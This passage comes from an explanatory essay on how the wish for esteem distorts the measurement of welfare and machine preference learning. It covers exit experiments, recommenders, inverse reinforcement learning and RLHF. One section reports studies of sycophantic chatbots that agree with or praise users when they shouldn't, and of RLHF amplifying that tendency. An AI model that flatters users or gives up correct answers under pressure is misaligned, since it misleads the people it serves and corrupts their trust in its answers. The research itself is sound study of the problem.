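This guilt creates a problem for experiments that price recognition or social pressure by what people give up to avoid it. Suppose a charity announces a visit, and for one woman, answering the door would be as bad as losing $10 and hiding would be as bad as losing $3. She would answer only if paid at least $7, so a study might put the harm of the visit at $7, but that is the difference between how bad the two options feel. A ban on such visits would be worth $3 to her if the charity gives notice and she hides, or $10 if it gives no notice and she answers.

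Bernheim and colleagues checked how large the error was in their own experiment by comparing the value of a game implied by people's decisions to leave it with the value implied by their reported feelings.

| Options in the game (participant, partner) | Value implied by decisions to leave | Value from feelings when nobody can leave | Value from feelings when people can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2, $1.50 or $4, $0 | $3.82 | $3.88 | $3.48 |
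| $2, $2 or $4, $0 | $4.11 | $5.01 | $4.25 |
| $2, $2 or $3.50, $0 | $3.87 | $4.77 | $3.76 |

The possibility of leaving creates two opposite errors. Leaving makes people feel guilty, so some stay even though they would rather have been given the payment, which makes the game look more attractive than it is. But being able to leave also makes the game less enjoyable, which makes it look less attractive. In the second and third games, the loss of enjoyment had the larger effect, and people's decisions to leave understated the game's value by about $0.90. In the first game, the two errors roughly cancelled out. We have no reason to expect the same balance in other studies, so we can't correct them by adding $0.90.

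In March 2025, Bernheim and colleagues surveyed 496 people about an imaginary visit from someone collecting for a children's hospital. They compared deliberately not answering the door with being out and seeing the visitor later on a doorbell camera. People expected to feel differently in the two cases on six of the seven scales. Among those inclined to be generous, guilt differed by more than 30 percent of the scale's range. The survey did not measure these feelings in money, but it suggests that people are worse off when they ignore a visitor than when they are out.

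Taubinsky also co-wrote the study by Butera and colleagues, which he and his co-authors now list among those open to this criticism. In that study, YMCA members said what they would pay to appear on a public list or stay off it. A member who rarely came might feel cowardly about paying to stay off it. If this felt as bad as losing $1, she would offer $1 less, and the study would understate how much a list that included everyone would hurt her.

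In the Red Cross experiment, people's stated prices predicted fairly well how publicity would affect their effort, but they may still not show whether publicity makes people better off. Effort depends on how much more publicity is worth at a higher score. If choosing to be public brought the same discomfort at every score, it would lower all the stated prices equally, which would change the estimated gain from publicity but not the predicted effort. On Prolific, the fitted curves imply an average gain of about 30 cents, so even a small discomfort would matter.

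### Would people admit to guilt?

The method relies on people's reports of unflattering feelings, but it can tolerate some dishonesty. If everyone admits to only half the guilt they feel, they will still avoid guilty options just as strongly. The weight estimated from their choices for each reported point of guilt will therefore be twice as large, and the final estimate will be correct.

The method fails if people are less honest about their own decisions than about the computer's. Suppose keeping all the money brings Norma 4 points of guilt if she chooses it and 1 if the computer does, but she reports 2 in the first case and 1 in the second. With double weight, these reports count as 4 and 2, so the estimated difference is 2 instead of 3, which understates how much she dislikes making the choice. If she exaggerated her guilt about her own decisions to seem conscientious, the error would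 go the other way. Two people may also both report a 5 on the scale when one feels much guiltier than the other.

Bernheim and colleagues had 187 participants rate their feelings before choosing. The ratings and their weights were about the same as when people rated their feelings after choosing, so participants don't seem to have adjusted their answers to justify their choices. But someone who wants to look decent to a researcher could misreport both before and after choosing.

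The weights must also stay the same when someone else decides. Encouragingly, weights estimated from games people could leave predicted choices well in games they couldn't leave. But nobody can run this check when the computer decides, because participants then make no choices.

The list of feelings might also be incomplete. If it had left out something important about fairness, people would have chosen the fairer option more or less often than their ratings predicted, and they didn't. But the list could still be missing a feeling that arises only when someone else decides. In another of the 2025 surveys, people imagined getting regular reminders to plan their finances, health care and careers. The feeling that differed most between signing up voluntarily and having the government require the reminders was anger, which was not one of the seven feelings in the experiment. Ratings of happiness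 and satisfaction might have captured some of that anger, but we don't know how much.

Unlike in the money games, having someone else decide can also make people worse off. In a third survey, 44 percent of respondents said a higher penalty for withdrawing retirement savings early would make them better off if they chose it themselves, but only 19 percent said so if the government imposed it. Some of this gap may have arisen because people who imagined choosing the penalty also imagined wanting it.

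Finally, Bernheim and colleagues assume that people ultimately care only about their own mental states. These include guilt, pride and concern for a partner as well as happiness. But the assumption still faces an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked and argued that we would have reasons not to plug in. Suppose a man's colleagues praise him to his face and laugh at him when he leaves the room. If he never finds out, he feels just as he would if they admired him, and the method would count him as equally well off. If he wanted their good opinion and not just the feeling of having it, the method would be wrong. Bernheim and colleagues accept that their assumption is open to dispute but argue that the same is true of every definition of well-being.

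## What goes wrong when machines learn preferences from choices made for esteem?

Streaming services, shops and chatbots learn preferences from what people click, buy and rate, and use them to make recommendations. They make these recommendations to people who are alone, recommend the same thing to millions at once, and change what people do next. A system that ignores the audience people had in mind when they chose can go wrong in each of these situations.

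### The public choice on a private evening

Maya uses a streaming service that shows her friends what she watches. A comedy is worth 1 to her and a documentary is worth 0, but when her friends can see her choice, the documentary also brings admiration worth 2. The documentary is then worth 2 in total and the comedy 1, so under the logit rule she picks the documentary 73 percent of the time.

The service records the titles Maya chose but not who could see her choices. It converts the 73–27 split into a utility gap of 1. Its utility function has no term for the audience, so it attributes the whole gap to the documentary. When Maya switches to private viewing, the service still recommends documentaries and predicts that she will choose them 73 percent of the time. She chooses them only 27 percent of the time, because the comedy's utility is now higher by 1. If half of the recorded evenings had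 been private, the overall split would have been 50–50, and the service would have inferred no preference, even though she has a clear one every evening.

More data of the same kind wouldn't help, for a reason that Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, set out formally. They write the feedback a machine receives from each evaluator as

observed reward = true reward + systematic bias + noise

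Averaging removes the noise but not the bias. If the bias makes a worse option look best, a learner that keeps getting better at winning approval will eventually choose the worse option almost every time. Its total loss grows in proportion to the number of choices. If Maya followed the service's advice on 100 private evenings, she would lose 100.

Ghasemi and Crowley don't model status in this argument. They had in mind evaluators such as those who are lazy or hostile, or who approve of whatever the machine already tends to do. But their proof applies whenever feedback keeps favouring the wrong option, and Maya's feedback does this as long as the service learns only from evenings she spends in company.

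The closest evidence for this failure is Braghieri's finding that students' public answers were less informative than their private ones. He didn't train a recommender on the answers, so it is an inference that doing so would lead to bad recommendations.

### What people value because it is rare

A little-known band is worth 1 to a listener for its music, plus 3·(1 − X) for the pleasure of knowing something that others don't, where X is the share of people who listen to it. A current hit is worth 2. When a tenth of people listen to the band, it is worth 3.7 to each of them, and a service that learns from their choices infers that the band is worth 1.7 more than the hit. But if the service recommends the band to everyone and they all listen, it will be worth only 1 to each of them, which is less than the hit.

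A service that keeps learning will detect people going back to the hit. They stop going back when two-thirds of people listen to the band, because the band is then worth 2 to everyone, the same as the hit. The service's predictions are now correct, but the band's early listeners have each lost 1.7.

If the service promoted the watch from the earlier example, there wouldn't be even this warning. Demand would grow because going without the watch would become so unpleasant, even as its owners became worse off than if the watch didn't exist.

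The argument for this second failure comes from a model. The TikTok experiment supports the model's premise, since users valued the app much more if few classmates were on it, but the experiment didn't involve a recommender. A recommendation could also disappoint most people because the band's early listeners have unusual taste in music, so the disappointment alone isn't evidence that those listeners sought status.

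### More of the same display

Recommendations also change the behaviour the service learns from next. The earlier formula for gifts, v + x·m, can also describe how many holiday photos a man posts each month. He would post 2 photos without an audience (v), and his concern for image (m) adds 2 more for each unit of visibility (x).

Suppose the service treats the number of photos he posts each month as a measure of how much he enjoys posting, and encourages him by setting next month's visibility to a quarter of this month's number. He starts with no audience and posts 2. Visibility rises to 0.5, so he posts 3, then to 0.75, so he posts 3.5. The number keeps rising towards 4. The service's estimate of his enjoyment nearly doubles, but the service caused the increase by making his photos more visible. If his m were 4, he would post 2, 4, 6 and then 8 photos, and the number would keep rising for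 as long as he had photos to post.

The example leaves out boredom, competition from other people's photos and suspicion of obvious display, all of which would slow the growth. It shows how the loop could work, but not that the loop is common or large.

### An enthusiast and a status seeker who act alike

A service could avoid some of these mistakes by recording who was watching the person choose. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identify a problem that remains even when a machine knows what a person would do in every situation.

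A person can be modelled as a reward function, which describes what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into actions and contains all her biases and weaknesses. The machine can learn only from her actions. For any reward function, some planner would produce exactly those actions, because a planner could ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring simple explanations, which is how scientists normally dismiss absurd ones, doesn't rule out such a planner. Their proof assumes that the computer language used to measure simplicity can express a few basic operations briefly. Three of the simplest explanations of anyone's behaviour are that she wants nothing and acts from habit, that she wants to do exactly what she does, and that she hates each of her actions and always does what she hates most. Reversing both parts of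 a sensible explanation, so that she wants the opposite and plans as badly as possible, adds almost nothing to its length.

They also argue, without proving it, that a sensible explanation must be longer than the absurd ones. It would have to specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

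The result matters for esteem because the rival explanations can be plausible. On public evenings, Maya behaves just like someone who loves documentaries. Observing private evenings may not distinguish a status seeker from an enthusiast either, because a status seeker may watch a documentary alone so that he can talk about it at work the next day.

Maya watches documentaries in company and comedies alone. Even this complete record has at least three plausible explanations, which predict the same choices but differ on what would suit her best. She may enjoy both comedies and admiration, and plan well, in which case her choices already suit her. She may value documentaries most but lack the willpower to watch them unless friends are looking, in which case a documentary would suit her better when she is alone too. Or she may care nothing for admiration but get flustered in company and pick whatever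 others approve of, in which case a comedy would suit her better even in company.

Recording visibility can therefore show that an audience changes her choice, but not whether the change is something she wants or a mistake. To tell which, the learner needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, or beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. People must rely on such assumptions too, since they routinely judge each other's motives and often agree. But in one study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. A learner that uses one group's assumptions may classify behaviour as vanity when another group would consider it good manners.

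### Why people teach when a machine is watching

Inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes that people act as they would if no machine were learning from them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that people have good reason to act differently when a machine is learning from them. In the paper's model, a human and a robot both act to maximize the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is.

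In their example, a woman values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49 and nobody is learning from her, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But with the robot learning from her, two staples would lead it to make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her, while one of each would lead it to make 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore makes one of each, giving up 0.02 to gain 4.1.

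If we count the robot's output, making two staples is worth 92·(1 − θ) to her and making one of each is worth 51. She therefore makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. If she were acting only for herself, she would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to choose demonstrations that teach quickly. In their simulations, a robot learned to navigate a grid, with 500 randomly drawn reward functions for each condition. The robot learned the reward more accurately and performed better when the simulated demonstrator was teaching it than when the demonstrator acted as if alone.

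People who teach and people who seek esteem both consider what an observer will conclude from their choices. A teacher wants that conclusion to be true, while someone seeking esteem wants it to be favourable, whether or not it is true. Suppose θ is 0.3, so that a paperclip is worth 0.3 to the woman and a staple 0.7, but she wants an onlooker to think she prefers paperclips. With no robot, making two paperclips instead of two staples leaves her 0.8 worse off. If a robot is learning from her, she also gets 90 paperclips worth 27 instead of 90 staples worth 63, so she loses 36.8 in total by pretending.

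A learner that will act on a person's behalf gives her a reason to be honest about her preferences. That reason is missing when the learner collects her ratings to serve strangers, because other people get what it produces.

### Turning down money to train an AI

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) tested whether people change their behaviour when a machine learns from it. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

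Each participant responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6, half from an AI and half from other people. The researchers paid a bonus of 5 percent of the participant's earnings from one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 cost 15 cents if that round was chosen. They told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session. These participants rejected low offers ($3 or less) more often than the 103 who heard nothing about training. Whether an offer came from a person or an AI made no significant difference.

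The participants might have rejected unfair offers to get better offers from the AI later. In a second experiment, 127 people expected to meet the AI they were training, 107 expected that only others would meet it, and 101 were in the control group. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group did, with no detectable difference between the two.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports the same shift across five experiments. Participants who had trained an AI kept rejecting unfair offers when they played again, even though the researchers told them their choices would no longer train anything. A learner that took either set of choices as ordinary behaviour would overestimate how much these people usually give up for fairness. Because the shift persists, a later session without AI training isn't a clean baseline.

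We don't know why the participants did this, because the researchers didn't ask about their motives (*Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Washington University in St. Louis). In the same article, Kool suggests that participants may just have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without thinking about what the AI would learn.

A follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), supports him. Some participants trained an AI that would later respond to their own proposals. Accepting low offers would have earned them more immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers from them, but they still rejected unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people relied more on intuition than on deliberate calculation. The rejections don't fit a teacher who only wants to earn more, though they could fit one who cares about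 fairness for its own sake.

Some of the effect could also come from a wish to look fair. In the 2023 experiments, the training groups saw a picture of a webcam in every round, as a reminder that the AI was learning, and the control group did not. The picture may have made people feel watched. Treiman and colleagues didn't include a group that saw the picture without any mention of training, so we can't separate the effect of the picture from the effect of knowing that the AI was learning.

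### Answers that flatter the person who rates them

Chatbots learn partly from people's ratings of their answers. Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it agrees with users or praises them when it shouldn't. Someone may give a high rating to an answer that praises her because it makes her feel better about herself, even if she isn't trying to impress anyone to gain status or yielding to social pressure to give the rating someone expects.

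People tend to like sycophantic answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic AI's answers 9 percent higher in quality than a non-sycophantic AI's, and said they were 13 percent more likely to use the sycophantic one again. The figures were the same in imagined and live chats.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Feeling understood is different from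 being flattered, and both can happen without an audience.

However, extra flattery doesn't always win more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned each person to one version of the same model, with different instructions for each version. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions with the model, and in another, 198 people used it for feedback on emails. People rated an "objective" version, which put accuracy first, as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But they didn't rate two deliberately sycophantic versions significantly higher than the model without special instructions.

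The ordinary model may already have been agreeable enough. In a separate test, it agreed with users' stated views 71.7 percent of the time, compared with 54.8 percent for the objective version and 89.5 percent for the most sycophantic one. When a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers, accuracy was 81.9 percent for the objective version, 59.6 percent for the ordinary model and 8.7 percent for the most sycophantic version. The simulated user was pressuring the model, so these accuracy figures don't show whether people rate answers under social pressure.

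### From a small preference to a habit of agreeing

Whether a chatbot learns to flatter depends on the ratings its developers collect. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three datasets in which people compared answers. They used an AI grader to score how strongly each answer validated the user and to judge whether the user's claim deserved validation.

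| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was therefore modest in the first two collections and almost absent in the third. It was often strongest where the user was right, in which case agreeing is a good answer. But when users made invalid claims about morals and relationships, the more agreeable answer was ahead by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and behind by 2.3 points in Community Alignment.

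The people comparing answers in Chatbot Arena were real users, while HH-RLHF asked paid workers to choose as if they had written the requests. Any praise in HH-RLHF was therefore for a role the workers were playing, yet the overall preference for agreement was largest there. This makes it less likely that people preferred agreement because they wanted to be flattered personally, though the datasets differ in too many ways to rule that out.

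Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model could learn the wrong lesson even from sound ratings. If most users' claims are correct, raters will have good reason to reward agreement, and the model may learn that agreement itself is good. A model that doesn't account for whether the claim is true credits the agreement for the high rating, just as Maya's service credits the documentary.

Training can then enlarge a small preference. Excluding ties, the preferred answer in HH-RLHF was the more agreeable one 59 percent of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.35 under the logit rule. Suppose half of a model's answers are agreeable, the answers differ in no other way, and training multiplies the odds of each answer by the exponential of four times its learned reward. After training, about 80 percent of the model's answers will be agreeable.

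*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) states that training increases sycophancy if sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the highly rewarded answers that the model can already produce. In its experiments, which deliberately added bias to the data, the measured tilt of the reward predicted the direction in which the model's behaviour changed. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the same mechanism and argues that it can apply to annotators' biases more generally, which could include a taste for prestige.

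The increase in sycophancy can also be small. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI judges whose grading instructions were based on values such as empathy and supportiveness. They chose values that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. After 1,000 steps, instructions that emphasized these values produced only 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that played them down.

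This work provides evidence for one half of the third failure, that a machine produces more of what its feedback rewarded. The other half, that people respond by displaying more themselves, is so far supported only by argument.

### What would count as evidence of status

In these comparisons, researchers varied how the assistant behaved or what people thought an AI would learn, but not who could see a person's rating. The results therefore contain no direct evidence that a machine has wrongly inferred a taste from a choice made for status. The webcam picture accidentally comes closest to providing such evidence.

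A streaming service could test this by randomly choosing half its users and hiding their activity from their friends. It would train one model on the visible choices and another on the hidden ones, then compare how well each predicted what people watched after switching to private viewing. Flattery from the service would please both halves equally, so it couldn't explain a difference between them.

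The kind of difference would also help distinguish a desire for admiration from a fear of ridicule. If people whose activity was hidden watched fewer prestigious documentaries, they had probably been watching some of them to be admired. If they watched just as many documentaries but a larger number of embarrassing comedies, they may have been avoiding ridicule without wanting to rank above anyone.

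## How could a preference learner take the wish for esteem into account?

Maya's streaming service attributed her choices to a love of documentaries rather than a wish for admiration because its utility function had no term for being observed. Estimating such a term requires little more than a record of who could see each choice. Predicting how the term changes when other people's behaviour changes is harder, because the learner has to model what observers will infer from a choice.

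### Splitting a donation into two terms

Suppose a charity asks some people to donate in private and others in front of their friends, and draws lots to decide who gets which request. In private 30 percent donate, and in public 60 percent do. Under the logit rule with β = 1,

log odds of donating = v + x·I

where v is the private value of donating rather than not donating, I is the image term, and x is 0 in private and 1 in public. The log odds are ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85 in private and ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 in public. So v is −0.85, and I is the difference, which is 1.25 before rounding.

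If a learner pools equal numbers of private and public choices, the donation rate is 45 percent and the learner infers a value of −0.20. That value predicts a donation rate 15 percentage points too high in private and 15 too low in public. The inferred value also depends on the mix of records. If nine-tenths of them came from public requests, the donation rate would be 57 percent and the learner would infer 0.28, so most people would appear to like donating.

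Without the lottery, people who enjoy being seen might choose the public request, and the learner would then count a difference between people as an effect of the audience. A third setting would help test the formula, which has two unknowns and so fits any two percentages perfectly. With half as many friends watching, visibility would be 0.5, and the formula would predict that about 44 percent donate. If 58 percent donated instead, being seen at all would matter more than the number of onlookers, as it seemed to in the Red Cross experiment.

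### When almost everyone donates

The image term of 1.25 comes from a population in which 60 percent donate in public. To predict what happens if that share changes, the learner has to model what observers infer.

The logit rule gives each person's utility a random part. If we treat this part as a lasting difference in how much people value donating, private values form a bell curve around −0.85. The 30 percent of people whose value is above zero donate in private. In public everyone's utility from donating rises by 1.25, so everyone with a private value above −1.25 donates, which is 60 percent. Observers who understand this conclude that a donor belongs to the more generous 60 percent. If esteem is proportional to how generous they think a person is,

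I = k·(donors' average private value − non-donors' average private value)

where k is how much people care about being thought generous. When a share p donates, the difference between the two averages is

[−p·ln(p) − (1 − p)·ln(1 − p)] / [p·(1 − p)]

At 60 percent the difference is 2.80, so k is 0.45. The learner can then calculate the image term for other shares and split it into the honour of being judged better than average and the shame of being judged worse.

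| Share who donate in public | Honour for donating | Shame for not donating | Image term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.91 | 0.39 | 1.30 |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 0.16 | 1.45 | 1.61 |
| 99% | 0.03 | 2.50 | 2.53 |

Suppose an employer lets staff donate by ticking a box on a form that their colleagues can see, and this convenience raises everyone's private value of donating by 2.9. A learner that keeps the image term at 1.25 predicts that 96.5 percent will donate. But refusing is more embarrassing when that many people donate, so more people donate, which makes refusing more embarrassing still. Recalculating the image term and the share in turn raises the share to 98.3 percent, then 98.7, until it settles at 99.0, where what observers infer matches what people do. The learner with the fixed term therefore predicts three and a half times as many refusals as there are.

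If the employer instead deducts the donation from everyone's pay and nobody can opt out, a donation is no longer evidence about the person who makes it, and the image term disappears. A learner that still counted 1.25 as a benefit of donating would be including esteem that none of the staff receive.

The image term grows here because of the assumed bell curve of private values. In Bénabou and Tirole's case of a few saintly people among many ordinary ones, the term shrinks as an act becomes common. The learner therefore also needs evidence about how private values are distributed.

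### What remains in private

The private value of −0.85 still includes self-image. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to give good motives to future brain-like AI, argues in *Social drives 2* that people get a faint version of others' approval just by imagining it, perhaps thousands of times a day. When someone he admires has praised one of his posts and he rereads it, he thinks he is picturing that person reading each paragraph. On this account, an anonymous donor may be picturing what her friends would think.

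Byrnes expects the fear of disapproval to affect people even when they are sure nobody will find out, at least in the short term, because the situation resembles past occasions when they were caught. Similarly, someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside stays anxious despite knowing the spider can't escape.

We can't tell from the two percentages how much of the private value is self-image. The total of −0.85 could include no self-image, or it could be −1.35 for the charity's work plus 0.50 for feeling generous. If the donor's friends stopped admiring donations, and the audience she imagines did too, private donations would stay at 30 percent in the first case and fall to 21 percent in the second. Hiding a choice therefore gives the learner a better baseline, but that baseline may still change with what her friends admire.

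### Inferring motives on a game show

Cognitive scientists have built working models in which people care what observers infer. Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, studied the British game show *Golden Balls*. Two players each secretly choose whether to split or steal a pot of money. They share it if both split, and neither gets anything if both steal. If only one steals, that player takes it all. Someone who cared only about money would always steal, but real contestants split about half the time. They may dislike unfair outcomes or not want to look greedy on television.

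In the model, Arthur's utility has a base part with three weights for how much he wants money, how much he dislikes getting more than Bella, and how much he dislikes getting less. It also has a reputational part, with three more weights for how much he cares what a rational audience would infer about each base weight from his choice. He wants the audience to think he cares little about money and dislikes inequality, and this matters more to him when the pot is larger. Houlihan and colleagues then work backwards from Arthur's choice to calculate the probability of each combination of the six weights and his belief about what Bella will do.

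Houlihan and colleagues compared their model's inferences with the judgements of people on MTurk who read about invented games. Both the model and the participants inferred that a player who split cared less about money and more about not seeming greedy than one who stole, and that a player who stole cared more about looking like a strong competitor. Houlihan and colleagues wanted to model how people explain each other's behaviour, so they did not test whether the explanations were true.

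The researchers also used the inferred motives to predict how strongly observers would expect a player to feel each of 20 emotions. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the full model scored 0.85 with 1,512 observers, and a version in which players cared only about money scored 0.66. For instance, the money-only version failed to predict that observers would expect a player who split and won half the pot to be about as joyful as one who stole all of it. But this version left out fairness as well as reputation, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the reputational terms contributed.

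One choice between two actions can't determine six weights and a belief. The model can give an answer because it starts from assumptions about which motives are common, and the researchers fitted those assumptions to people's judgements. A learner that applied the model to real contestants would largely adopt the public's opinion of them.

### A polite answer about a bad poem

In *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020) isolated the image term by fitting the same model with and without it. They asked 202 people to imagine that Bob has recited a poem and wants Ann's opinion. Participants knew how good Ann thought the poem was, from zero to three hearts, and whether she wanted to be informative, kind or both. They chose what she would say by combining "It was" or "It wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing".

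In the full model, Ann's utility is a weighted sum of how much Bob learns about the poem, how good he feels and what he concludes about her, minus a small penalty for longer sentences. If the poem is terrible, saying so hurts Bob and calling it amazing misleads him. "It wasn't terrible" is neither very informative nor very kind, but it suggests that Ann wants to be both. Participants often chose such phrases when the poem was bad and Ann had both goals, although nobody had told them that she cared about her image.

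The full model explained 97 percent of the variation in answers, compared with 92 percent without the image term and 96 percent without kindness. Yoon and colleagues also compared the versions using a measure that penalizes models flexible enough to fit almost anything, and by that measure the full model explained the data at least 50,000 times better than the next best version.

Leaving out the image term also distorted the other estimates. When Ann wanted to be both kind and informative, the full model's weights were 0.11 for kindness, 0.36 for information and 0.54 for image. Without the image term, they rose to 0.46 for kindness and 0.54 for information. The weights have to add up to 1, so the image term's weight had to go elsewhere, but about two-thirds of it went to kindness. An analyst using the smaller model would have thought Ann about four times as concerned with Bob's feelings as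 the full model implied.

The participants were predicting what a fictional woman would say, and their own reputations were not at stake. The model also assumes that Bob is a little naive. He wonders whether Ann is being honest or kind, but he never suspects that she is managing his opinion of her. In the donation example, an equally naive audience would judge people who tick the box in front of colleagues as if they had done so in private. This small difference in how observers reason would raise the learner's forecast of refusals from 1.0 to 2.7 percent of the staff.

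### Newer models of hidden motives

Two more recent models extend these methods without adding a term for reputation. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, had people choose between two ways of dividing money with another player, who predicted their choices. They compared 526 utility functions and found that most people give a stranger's payoff positive weight, but weight their own about nine times as heavily. They warn that when a function leaves out a motive, its effect is attributed to the remaining terms, as happened with Ann's kindness. Without a term for altruism, for example, a generous person appears to dislike inequality.

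Stanley and colleagues deliberately set reputation and self-image aside, arguing that reputation can't affect a one-off choice with a passive recipient. But the same pairs met repeatedly, and the predictors saw each choice after guessing it. Some of the estimated generosity could therefore reflect a wish to look generous.

The experiment also casts doubt on the assumption that observers' beliefs match behaviour. Predictors at first expected people to mind being behind more than being ahead, but the choosers' decisions implied the opposite. If observers can be this wrong, a learner may do better to ask people what they think others would conclude about them than to calculate what others should conclude.

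Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, model who is present instead of what they infer. Friends may happily take bites from the same burrito, while colleagues would rather find a knife. In the model, the discomfort of an action is

risk·(1 − intimacy)^γ

where risk measures how exposed or vulnerable the action makes people, intimacy runs from 0 to 1, and γ sets how quickly closeness reduces the discomfort. If risk is 4 and γ is 1, sharing the burrito has a discomfort of 3.6 at an intimacy of 0.1 and of 0.4 at an intimacy of 0.9. In six experiments with 1,554 participants, Chen and colleagues again used people's judgements as the benchmark. They found that the model captured what people inferred about a pair's wishes, surroundings and relationship.

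Two colleagues may find it awkward to share food even if neither thinks less of the other, so discomfort is different from lost esteem. But the donation learner could still use the same idea by giving friends and strangers separate image terms. Chen and colleagues also use a language model to list what else the pair could have done and to rate each option. A preference learner could do the same when its records contain only the option someone chose, although the language model's mistakes would affect the estimated motives.

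### Planning for an observer

The models so far consider one decision at a time. When someone makes a series of choices, each one can change what an observer thinks of all the others. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) describes a framework for such a series that Shuwa Miura and Shlomo Zilberstein proposed in 2021. An agent can be one of several types, which may differ in their goals, intentions or abilities. The observer updates the probability of each type after every action, and the agent's score depends on those probabilities.

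Suppose a robot is heading for one of two doors and scores more when a person can tell which one. It will veer towards its door early, even if this makes the path longer. If the person is instead inferring whether the robot's type is "generous" or "selfish", the score becomes a kind of image utility.

The framework calculates behaviour from a known objective, so it doesn't infer anyone's motives. To turn it into a preference learner, we would have to search for the objective that best explains the observed behaviour, solving the whole planning problem again for each candidate. In most of the cases Miura and Zilberstein study, the observer interprets each action as if the agent were only pursuing its goal and not trying to influence the observer, so the observer, like Bob, would be easy to impress.

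### Recovering payoffs from a game

Inverse game theory allows for people responding to one another. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) defines its usual problem as finding the unknown payoffs of a game that would make the observed play a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody could gain by changing only their own action. Many sets of payoffs usually qualify. For example, if every outcome is worth zero to everyone, any behaviour is an equilibrium.

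The earlier watch example shows why this matters for status. If two neighbours both own a watch, we can infer from the equilibrium only that each prefers having one while the other does. Each could be 40 worse off than if watches didn't exist, as in that example, or 40 better off.

Researchers often narrow the possibilities by assuming that people choose noisily, as in the logit rule. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) points out that this assumption gives a unique equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) recovers payoffs in such games by also assuming that the payoffs are a weighted sum of known features. It proves that its estimates converge on the right answer under these assumptions, which is a mathematical benchmark rather than a test on people.

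If the analyst assumes the game is zero-sum, they can work out how much your neighbour's purchase hurts you from how eager he is to make it. But that assumption rules out the product trap, because the two neighbours couldn't both end up worse off than before, and the watches leave them 80 worse off in total. A contest over rank alone might be zero-sum, but it stops being so once people spend money to win it.

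Without such an assumption, the analyst needs some other way to choose among the solutions. According to *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026), most approaches resolve the ambiguity with further modelling assumptions or a selection rule fixed in advance, such as choosing the solution that adds as little as possible to what is in the data. Such a rule gives a single answer, but no evidence about whether the neighbours wanted the watches or feared being without one. These methods also generally treat payoffs as depending on what players do. Because esteem depends on what players believe, as in the psychological games described earlier, the analyst would need data on beliefs too.

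### Rank or approval?

The designer of a learner also has to choose whether its new term should measure a person's rank or other people's approval. Byrnes argues for approval. He thinks people have an innate drive that makes it pleasant when their friends and idols feel good about them, and unpleasant when they don't. The drive leads people to seek credit and avoid blame, to want to be liked and admired, and to follow norms. He sees prestige-seeking as one result of this drive rather than its aim.

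Suppose you enjoy bringing Zoe good news. If you want prestige, you enjoy it because Zoe will admire you more in future. Byrnes thinks you enjoy it because Zoe is happy with you now. He calls the difference minor because both explanations predict more or less the same behaviour. Choices like this one therefore give a preference learner little reason to favour either explanation.

The choice between an approval term and a rank term matters more when everyone does the same thing. If all your colleagues give $50, giving $50 too probably satisfies a wish for their approval, while a wish for rank would lead you to give $60. Veblen and Duesenberry's disagreement about equal incomes was over much the same question. An approval term should also depend on whose approval the person wants. Byrnes observes that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore the norms of 40-year-olds, so a learner that only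 counted onlookers would miss this difference.

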